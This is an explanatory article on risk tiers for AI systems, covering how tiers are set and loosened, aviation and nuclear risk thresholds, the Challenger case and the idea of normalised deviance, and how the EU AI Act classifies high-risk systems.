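# Risk tiers for AI systems: how they are set, how systems move between them, and whether repeated loosening makes risk seem normal

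## What a risk tier is and how its rules can loosen

A risk tier is a class of systems or actions that raise the same level of concern and carry the same duties. Governments and companies use tiers to decide how much checking an AI system needs. A spam filter and a program that screens job applicants may run on similar software, but the European Union's 2024 AI Act places very few requirements on the spam filter and many on the screening program. AI developers also sort their own models, and put stronger security around any that could help someone build a weapon. Some software tools sort each action an AI agent takes.

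Escalation moves a system to a stricter tier, and de-escalation moves it to a laxer one. Legislators and companies also rewrite the tiers themselves, and several recent rewrites have loosened the rules. Safety researchers have long worried about such changes. People may relax a rule because they have learned something about the risk, or only because they have got used to it.

### Why regulators and developers use tiers

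The basic argument for risk tiers is that a system's duties should be proportionate to its risk. If every system had the same duties, they would either waste effort on harmless systems or be too light to stop dangerous ones. Tiers also make decisions predictable, since a company that knows its tier knows its obligations before it spends money on a product. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, gives both reasons for its own risk-based rules in *Nuclear Reactor Risk*.

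Agencies also have too few inspectors to examine everything, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises governments to match the frequency of inspections to the level of risk. Risk-based regulation became popular in Britain in the 1990s partly because of this shortage and partly because policymakers thought existing rules burdened industry too much. Reducing the burden on low-risk activity was part of the purpose from early on, so a looser rule does not prove that something has gone wrong.

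The drawback of tiers is that they divide a continuous range of risk at fixed points. Nearly identical systems can carry very different duties if a boundary falls between them. Within a tier, the duties stay the same even if systems differ greatly in risk or one of them becomes much more dangerous. A company whose product is near a boundary also has a reason to describe or build it so that it falls just below. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists strategic misclassification as an unsolved problem.

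### Risk, and what scale does to it

Safety engineers usually define risk as the severity of a harm times its likelihood. For software that may serve a hundred people or a hundred million, it helps to write the amount of use as a separate factor:

risk = probability of a fault per use × severity of the harm per fault × exposure (the number of uses)

According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration already considers how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to hurt the patient, and how many patients the device will reach.

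Suppose a system produces a fault in 1 of every 10,000 uses. At 100 uses a day, it produces one fault every 100 days. At a million uses a day, it produces 100 faults a day. Each fault does the same harm, but the expected harm per day is 10,000 times greater. A change of scale can therefore justify a new tier even when the system has not changed.

The formula needs a number for each factor, and nobody has a good estimate of the probability for the most capable AI models. Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds show that a harm is possible but leave out much of what determines how likely it is, such as who might want to misuse the model. Capability thresholds also make it harder to say how strong the safeguards need to be, because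 they don't specify a particular accident or attack to guard against.

### What places a system in a tier

A trigger is the fact that puts a system in its tier. Regulators and developers use six main kinds:

- Listed use: the EU AI Act names uses, such as screening job applicants, and applies its full requirements to systems meant for them.
- Training compute: the same Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.
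- Questionnaire score: Canadian federal departments answer a set of questions about an automated decision system, and the total score gives its impact level.
- Tested capability: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tie stronger security and deployment controls to what a model can do, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes.
- Permit stage: California lets a driverless-car company do more on public roads with each further permit it obtains.
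- Single action: software that supervises an AI agent can let it read a file freely and stop it for approval before it deletes one.

Each of these triggers has a different weakness. A compute figure is easy to check but is a poor guide to what the model will do in practice. A capability test measures the danger more directly, but its result depends on how hard the testers tried. A trigger based on listed uses depends on how the provider describes the product's purpose.

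### Three ways that treatment loosens

The treatment of a system can become laxer by three routes:

- Moving the system: a provider rewrites the stated purpose of its hiring software so that it no longer falls under a listed use.
- Moving the line: a legislature raises a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, and models between the two figures drop out of the tier.
- Changing the duties: the NRC proposes to keep its limits on radiation doses and drop the duty to hold doses as far below them as is reasonably achievable, as McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

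Cutting or delaying a tier's duties is the easiest form of loosening to miss. The tier's name, its boundary and the systems in it stay the same, so someone who looked only at the classification would see no change.

### How aviation and nuclear power fix acceptable risk in advance

Older industries settle how much risk is acceptable before a product comes up for approval. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, and found that in all four a government body defines acceptable risk and companies must prove they meet it. They found that AI developers mostly govern themselves.

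Aviation has the most explicit scheme. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration sorts failures by the harm they would do and pairs each class with a probability. Failures with no effect on safety have no limit. For the other four classes the limits, all of them orders of magnitude, are:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
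|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one per 10 million flight hours for all system faults together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of one per billion flight hours. The number rests on two rough guesses and a round figure, but it is useful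 because regulators wrote it down early and have not changed it since the 1970s. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable, and it does not accept a calculation that meets the target if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Nuclear regulators also set figures, but they differ. Britain treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, and operators must keep reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For damage to the reactor core, the US figure is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and Behrens and Özcan report a French figure ten times stricter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission insists that its safety goals are "goals" and not limits. All these thresholds are choices about how much risk a society will accept. Chauncey Starr, the engineer who pioneered risk analysis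 for nuclear power, held that people's acceptance of a risk cannot be separated from how they perceive it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) revives his point in arguing that AI safety work has never settled how safe is safe enough.

Under the NRC's procedure for relaxing a rule, a plant operator that wants to loosen its own licence terms must first consider why each requirement existed. It must then show, with an analysis of the plant as built and run, that any added risk is small. The NRC tracks the cumulative effect of these changes so that it doesn't miss a long series of small increases, and it expects the data and methods to be open to public review. The operator may not offset a rise in likely accidents with a cut in unlikely ones. It must also use the same analysis to look for places where the rules should be tighter. Under draft guidance that the NRC (1997)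 described, a plant already above the 1-in-10,000 figure could not normally add any risk.

### Telling a justified revision from normalised risk

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in a study of the Space Shuttle Challenger disaster, gave the name "normalisation of deviance" to the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because no harm has yet followed. Applied to risk tiers, the idea needs a test that can come out either way. A loosening counts as normalisation when it meets three conditions:

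1. People now accept something that they formerly ruled out.
2. Their grounds are familiarity, the lack of harm so far, cost, or the conduct of rivals.
3. The old standard has stopped being the point of reference.

A loosening is a justified revision when it is based on new evidence that the risk is lower, or better controlled, than people thought. This depends on the reasons for the decision, not its outcome, so a risk can be normalised even if it never hurts anyone.

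A lack of harm is the hardest ground to judge, because a clean record is good evidence only if the system has been used enough. If a system fails on average once in 10,000 uses, runs 100 times a day and has independent faults, it has about a 74 per cent chance of showing no faults in a month. A clean month is therefore very little evidence that the rate is lower. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, the operator would need roughly 30,000 uses without a fault, which would take 300 days at that pace or about 45 minutes at a million uses a day. For aviation's rate of one in a billion, it would take about three billion flight hours, so engineers have to analyse how failures could combine instead of waiting to see. A long clean record can support a looser rule against common faults, but it is much weaker evidence about the rare and very severe harms for which the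 strictest tiers exist.

AI developers increasingly judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, including other companies' models. This makes sense, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But it also means that rivals' riskier releases raise the baseline for the next model. If each release adds a tenth to the risk of the one before, every step looks modest, yet after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times its starting level. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk climbs unnoticed. They note that European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be no riskier than the existing state of the art. AI developers, however, don't share a baseline. Some compare a new model with human performance, some with their own previous model and some with a competitor's.

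Some cases will not yield a verdict. Companies and governments often loosen a rule for several reasons at once, and they may keep the evidence to themselves. "Cannot be told" is then the right answer, though it counts against whoever withheld the evidence. Four questions help to settle a case:

1. Who may move the line?
2. On what evidence do they move it?
3. Do they publish the change?
4. Have they ever tightened treatment again?

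The last question matters because, over time, evidence about risk should sometimes support tightening the rules and sometimes support loosening them. A body that has only ever loosened its rules has either been very lucky in what it learned or has not been following the evidence.

The proposed change to the American radiation rule shows how the test works. The NRC has published the proposal and would make the change itself, after President Trump ordered it to adopt "science-based" limits and set out to quadruple nuclear generation. The case for the change is weaker on evidence. The existing duty rests on a model in which every dose, however small, carries some risk of cancer, and Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that at low doses it is very hard to tell which cancers radiation caused. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters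 that the aim was to remove ambiguity and that the dose limits would stay the same. Clearer rules may well help companies build reactors faster, but they are not evidence that low doses are safer than people believed. The change was still pending in late August, when Brumfiel (2026) covered it in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. It does not qualify as a justified revision on the reasons given in public, but we cannot tell whether it is normalisation until the commission issues a final rule and shows what evidence it relied on.

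## The Space Shuttle Challenger: where the idea of normalised risk comes from

The idea of normalised risk comes from the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A joint in one of its two booster rockets had failed. NASA graded the shuttle's parts by how much harm their failure could do, and had moved this joint to the strictest grade three years earlier. It then excused the joint from that grade's main requirement and kept flying as damage to the seals got worse. The Rogers Commission, a presidential inquiry, reconstructed this history in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

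### How NASA graded the joint

Each booster was a stack of steel segments that crews joined at the launch site. Each of these "field joints" had two rubber O-rings to keep the burning gas inside, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty to shield the rings from the heat. In a 1977 test, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, found that the joint opened slightly under pressure when they had expected it to close. The gap could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol did not think the opening would cause significant problems, and the two-ring design stayed.

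In NASA's grading, Criticality 1 meant the failure of a single part could destroy the shuttle and its crew. Criticality 1R meant failure could have the same result, but the part had a backup. NASA graded the joint 1R in November 1980, although it had written in its own entry for the joint that the second ring might not seal once pressure passed about 40 per cent of the expected maximum. After more tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup was unreliable, and on 17 December 1982 they changed the grade to 1.

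New evidence justified this escalation, but the stricter grade changed very little about how NASA treated the joint. The shuttle programme required systems of this kind to survive a single failure, and the joint no longer met that requirement, so NASA headquarters approved a waiver on 28 March 1983. The shuttle flew a week later. Glynn Lunney, a former shuttle programme manager, told the Rogers Commission that he had still expected the second ring to work in all but extreme cases. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

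### How damage became the baseline

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. The main steps by which they came to accept it were:

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Gas had eroded a first ring by 0.053 inches | Did not discuss it at the next flight's readiness review |
| 10th, February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted it, because they calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches and a ring cut by 0.095 inches had sealed in a test |
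| 15th, January 1985 | Gas had passed first rings, and heat had reached a second ring | Accepted the risk for the next flight |
| 17th, April 1985 | A first ring at the nozzle had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second had also eroded | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The Commission's flight-by-flight table shows damage or heating of the booster O-rings on 2 of the first 9 flights and 12 of the next 15. Part of the increase came from a safety check in which crews pumped air into each joint to test for leaks. Over time they raised the pressure so that the putty could not hide a bad seal. The air also blew holes in the putty, and during flight those holes let jets of hot gas reach the rings. Both organisations knew about this side effect. As the test pressure went up, the share of flights with damage at the nozzle joints rose from 12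 to 56 and then to 88 per cent.

The launch constraint of July 1985 was supposed to stop flights until NASA had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed it and then waived it, because his team had concluded that the ring at the nozzle was faulty from the start and that a leak check at higher pressure would have caught it. But the erosion was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later suggested to him that this also cast doubt on the calculation for the field joints, on which he had put no constraint. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never learned of this one. Five days before Challenger's launch, staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed.

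### The teleconference before the launch

Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol had tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes. In flight, the second ring had well under a second to seal.

On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F, the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had no temperature limit for the joint and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. Someone else pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at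 75°F.

Thiokol's managers then conferred privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections but had no figures to settle the matter. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching. Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol normally had to show that its motor was ready, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

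NASA and Thiokol had looked only at flights with damage, which showed no clear link with temperature, although they also had data from the undamaged flights. When the Commission added those flights, the link was obvious. All four flights at 63°F or below had heat damage in the field joints, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Even the engineers' proposed limit of 53°F shows how far the baseline had shifted. They took that temperature from the January 1985 flight, on which gas had got past the first ring in two field joints, and treated it as the edge of safe experience.

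### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan began her research expecting to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules, as she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The archives convinced her that NASA had a clear procedure for these decisions and had followed it. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she argued that the procedure itself had led people to accept more and more damage. The process has five steps:

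1. A part behaves in a way that its designers did not predict.
2. Engineers look for the cause, run tests and often make a repair.
3. They judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, and managers approve the next flight.
4. The shuttle returns safely, which seems to confirm the analysis.
5. When damage appears again, engineers compare it with the damage they have already accepted, and no longer with the original design.

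The last step makes the process cumulative. The damage moved further from what the designers had intended, but at each review people could truthfully report that it was close to what they had seen before, so nobody ever had to approve the whole change at once.

The warnings were also hard to read. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes three kinds. Some were mixed, because a clean flight often followed a damaged one and engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Others seemed too unusual to happen again, such as the cold of January 1985. The rest became so frequent that they looked like normal operation. The shuttle was experimental and had anomalies on every mission, so one more did not stand out. Senior reviewers depended on the booster team for their information, and reports lost detail as they moved up. An 18-page analysis of the January 1985 damage reached headquarters as a single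 chart that did not mention temperature.

The O-rings meet the test for normalisation fairly clearly. NASA accepted erosion that the design had ruled out, relied heavily on safe returns, and replaced the design standard with past experience. The tests on cut rings were real evidence that a damaged ring could seal, but not that a cold ring would seal in time.

### What 24 safe flights could prove

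Suppose that a system has the same probability of failure, *p*, on every trial. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For the 24 flights before Challenger, the bound is about 12 per cent, so the record was compatible with a loss rate as high as one shuttle in every eight or nine flights.

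The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four safe flights were weak evidence for choosing between these figures, because such a run had a 79 per cent chance of happening if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were. Supporting the managers' figure from flight records alone would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss, or more than 800 years of daily flights. The record of other solid-fuel rockets was a better guide. They had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, and Feynman thought that even with special care a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times and was lost twice, or about once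 in 68 flights.

The 12 per cent bound also assumes that every flight is alike, but the Commission put Challenger's joint temperature at 31°F, far colder than on any earlier flight. Counting only lost shuttles leaves out the damage on flights that returned. Managers argued that there was a "safety factor of three" because erosion had reached only a third of the ring's radius. Feynman answered that a new bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

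### Columbia and whether the lesson held

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. Insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. NASA had known for years that the tank shed foam and had come to regard the foam loss as safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the organisational causes of the two disasters and found few differences.

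NASA had made serious changes after Challenger. It recorded all anomalies so that staff could follow them over time, let engineers take part in every stage of the readiness reviews, and brought astronauts into management. It only partly followed the Commission's advice on independent oversight. It created a central safety office, but Vaughan reports that each space centre kept its own safety staff and paid them with money from the programmes they were meant to check, which left them dependent on the people whose work they might delay.

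The Board's findings support Vaughan's theory less than they appear to. She worked on its staff, and NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the accidents. But the history of foam damage does not depend on her interpretation. It is good evidence that NASA had not solved the problem, though much weaker evidence that other organisations behave the same way.

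### Objections to the theory

One objection is that the pattern is visible only in hindsight, because investigators who know which part failed can pick its warnings out of thousands of others. Vaughan accepts much of this, and part of her point is that the warnings looked ordinary to the people who received them. But some people did see the danger beforehand. Ray objected to the joint in 1977, and in July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in writing that a field joint could fail and kill a crew. People can also check whether a standard has moved without knowing the outcome. Anyone who compared the accepted erosion with the original design in 1985 could have seen the change.

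The Rogers Commission put more weight on management choices. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to please a major customer. Two NASA officials told the commission in interviews that headquarters had approved the 1983 waiver so that the next shuttle could fly, although the official who signed the waiver denied this. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) explains that NASA had won funding for the shuttle by promising that it would nearly pay for itself, so keeping to the schedule became essential. She argues that this pressure worked mainly by shaping what people considered normal. NASA did stop flights for dangers it recognised as clear, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine.

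Vaughan's account explains the years of gradual acceptance better than the idea of reckless managers does. The managers responsible for the decisions moved to other posts or retired early after Challenger, yet NASA still made a similar mistake with the foam. The Commission's account better fits the night before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers objected openly and their managers overruled them. Vaughan's claim that NASA followed its rules also needs qualifying, because Marshall did not report the launch constraint as those rules required.

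A harder problem for the theory is that organisations accept many anomalies that never cause a disaster. Feynman found one in the shuttle's main engines. Cracks kept appearing in the turbine blades. The US aviation regulator treated any crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete break. It also dropped a rule that test engines must run for twice the time it certified, and set the new limit at a running time at which cracks had already appeared. Feynman thought this closely resembled what had happened with the O-rings, but all three engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

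The usual reply is that normalisation is about the reasons for accepting a risk, not the outcome. The theory can therefore help identify a standard that has slipped without good evidence, but not estimate how likely an accident is. That estimate would require following all the accepted anomalies and counting how many led to harm. Vaughan has also studied American air traffic control, which has tight budgets too but has mostly stayed safe. However, controllers handle standardised aircraft, while the shuttle was experimental, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation. The term has nonetheless spread well beyond spaceflight, and the security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied it to AI agents.

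### Safety terms in military AI

A standard can also slip when people keep its vocabulary but change what the words mean. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that this is happening in military AI, and call it "safety revisionism". One of their examples is the safety case, which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers make this argument against an existing limit. Under one common scale, for example, the strictest grade of safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the least strict once in every 10. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set the limit itself.

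Khlaaf and West make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In computer security, the term means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use it to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, often with no specific use in mind. Khlaaf and West fear that officials who hear familiar terms will assume a model has met defence standards when it has only passed general tests. They believe talk of an arms race with China makes this mistake more likely by presenting fast adoption as a security goal in its own right.

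One reasonable reply is that words often change meaning between fields without anyone lowering a standard. Another is that a general-purpose model has no single use for which engineers could write a traditional safety case, and testing what it can do may reveal dangers that an assessment of one intended use would miss. Khlaaf and West themselves accept that applying systematic safety methods to capability tests can be constructive.

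NASA had a written design standard for its O-rings, so investigators could measure how far the agency had departed from it. Khlaaf and West acknowledge that AI in general has no such starting point. The argument that risk has been normalised is stronger where a military already has safety standards for the equipment a model will help run. It would be persuasive if a military had used general tests to approve a model for a task where the military's existing standards set a specific failure rate that the model could not meet.

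## The EU AI Act: tiers set by what a system is used for

The EU AI Act assigns an AI system to a tier mainly according to what people use it for. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies to providers, who develop AI systems and supply them in the European Union, and to deployers, who use them in their work. It is a written standard against which any later loosening can be measured. Legislators have already changed it once, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the resulting text with additions and deletions marked.

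### The four groups

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, describes four levels of risk:

| Group | Examples | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Social scoring, inferring employees' emotions | Nobody may supply or use AI for these purposes |
| High-risk systems (Article 6) | Software that sorts CVs, AI in robot-assisted surgery | Risk management, data checks, logs, human oversight and a formal assessment before sale |
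| Systems with transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbots, deepfake generators | People must know that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost nothing beyond a general duty to support staff's knowledge of AI |

Many of the prohibitions depend on purpose or effect. Manipulative AI is illegal only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find someone suspected of a serious crime. They need permission from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start without it and request it within 24 hours.

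A provider may sell a high-risk system, but it must first identify the risks, check that its training data are suitable, write technical documentation, make the system keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. It must then carry out a conformity assessment, which formally demonstrates that the system meets these requirements. For most listed uses, the provider does this itself, without an outside body. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform the people it affects. Public bodies, and some private companies such as lenders, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These duties will apply to listed uses from December 2027 and to regulated products from August 2028.

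The Act gives providers much freedom to decide how safe a high-risk system has to be. They must test it against thresholds chosen beforehand and judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the law sets no numerical limits like those in aviation. European standards bodies are supposed to supply more of the detail. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

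The transparency duties are mainly meant to prevent deception. Providers must make sure that people know when they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that software can identify it as synthetic. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when software is reading their emotions. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems.

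Emotion recognition software shows how much the tier depends on use. A company that uses it to gauge its staff's mood breaks the law. If a shop uses the same software on its customers, the system is high-risk and the shop has to tell them it is in use. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules based on their capabilities.

### Two routes to the high-risk tier

A system can become high-risk through product-safety law or through a list of uses. The product route, in Article 6(1), has two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product. This requirement comes from older legislation, so the tier of an AI component depends partly on how dangerous legislators thought the product was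 before it contained AI.

In a lift, for example, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component because its purpose is safety. Software that sends lifts to busy floors to shorten the wait has no safety purpose, and since July 2026 the Act has expressly excluded systems used solely for things like convenience, efficiency or performance. But the scheduling software still counts as a safety component if a fault in it could endanger people. Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, or now to machinery, so the EU has to write matching requirements into the laws for those sectors.

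The other route, in Article 6(2), covers the uses in Annex III. They fall into eight areas:

- Biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance
- Critical infrastructure, such as safety controls for water or electricity
- Education, such as admissions and the marking of exams
- Employment, such as recruitment, promotion and dismissal
- Essential services, such as credit scoring and public benefits
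- Law enforcement, such as judging how reliable evidence is
- Migration and border control, such as assessing asylum claims
- Justice and democracy, such as helping judges to interpret the law

The list is narrower than these headings suggest, because each area includes only specific uses. A program for booking meeting rooms is not high-risk just because a personnel department uses it. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines for critical infrastructure cover only systems that directly protect the physical infrastructure and exclude those meant solely for cybersecurity.

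### The exemption for minor tasks

Some systems match a listed use but have little influence on anyone's life. Article 6(3) takes such a system out of the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing a decision. It must also meet one of four conditions, which the recitals of the Act's original text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), illustrate with examples:

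1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a document.
3. It looks for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
4. It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing files.

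A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. This rule matters because many of the listed uses consist of evaluating people. It also stops a provider from arguing that an evaluation is harmless because someone else makes the final decision.

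A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before it supplies the system, and must give it to the authorities if they ask. It must also register the system in an EU database. The entry names the condition the provider relies on, but since July 2026 it no longer has to summarise the provider's reasons. Legislators wanted to make registration simpler and more proportionate, and providers must still write the full assessment. The change most affects outsiders, such as journalists and rejected applicants, who can see that a company has claimed an exemption but cannot easily check whether the claim is sound.

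A larger gap is that providers who decide their system does not match any listed use do not have to assess it under Article 6(4) or enter it in the database. A company that wants to avoid attention therefore has a reason to argue that its product is outside Annex III altogether.

### What the draft guidelines add

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification. The Commission missed that date and published a draft in May, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have adopted one by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

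The most important part of the draft deals with intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. Providers could therefore try to choose their own tier through the wording of these materials. Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially if such uses are feasible and easy to foresee. Banning high-risk use in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk tier if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use.

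This strict reading could put many general assistants in the high-risk tier unless their providers rewrote all their materials, so the Commission may come under pressure to soften it. It would also give providers a reason to write consistent exclusions, even if they expected some customers to ignore them. The draft makes that strategy harder but does not prevent it.

*Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, reports that the draft also covers human involvement and AI agents. The Act itself gives human involvement a limited role in classification. Annex III describes what a system is for, and most of its entries do not distinguish software that decides from software that advises. A system therefore stays in the high-risk tier even if a person has the final say, unless it also qualifies for the exemption. Cuatrecasas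 reports that the draft does not treat a system as preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. This is sensible, because a busy official may follow a recommendation without examining it. The Act's rules on human oversight include a warning about this tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal, have no tier of their own. They are hard to classify by intended purpose because they can do so many things. Suppose a company sells an agent that will "handle anything in your inbox", and an employer tells it to deal with 300 job applications. Under the draft's approach to intended purpose, the agent is probably high-risk from the start, because the advertising covers that task and nothing excludes it. If the company had clearly ruled out recruitment in all its materials, the employer would be changing the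 agent's purpose, even though its abilities would be the same.

### How a system moves between tiers

A system usually changes tier because someone gives it a new purpose. Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other third party that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. A company also takes on those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one, although the tier then stays the same. The original provider normally has to help the new one with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A small firm that repurposes a general tool could therefore have to meet the full requirements with little help from the company that built it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these rules.

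Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment if it is substantially modified. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Systems that keep learning after sale would otherwise need constant reassessment, so their providers can describe the expected changes in advance, and those changes do not count as substantial modifications. For example, a hiring system could update itself every month as long as its error rates stay within the range the provider documented at the start.

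Under this rule, the provider has to compare each update with the original assessment, so a long series of small changes cannot become the new baseline, as damage to the O-rings did at NASA. But for most listed uses the provider both writes the plan and assesses it, so nobody outside the company may notice if the permitted range is too wide.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can correct a provider's classification. If an authority has good reason to doubt an exemption, Article 80 requires it to evaluate the system. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to comply and can set a deadline. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules also faces a fine. Fines for breaching a provider's main duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling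 for smaller firms.

The authorities can use the database to decide which exemptions to check, so the shorter entries make their job somewhat harder. Article 80 also applies only to providers that claimed the exemption. If a provider decided that its system was never on the list, an authority would probably have to learn about the system from a complaint or an inspection, then act under its general powers.

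A provider can move a system to a lower tier without permission, by removing a feature or narrowing the stated purpose in all its materials and then reclassifying the system. This is reasonable if the product has really changed, but if only the description has, the safeguard is an authority that looks at how customers use the product.

### An example: software for job applications

Suppose that a company sells software to help employers deal with job applications, and adds features over time:

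| What the software does | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises each application | Probably exempt | It prepares material for a recruiter and does not evaluate the applicant |
| Ranks the applicants | High-risk | Evaluating candidates is a listed use, and the ranking almost certainly involves profiling |
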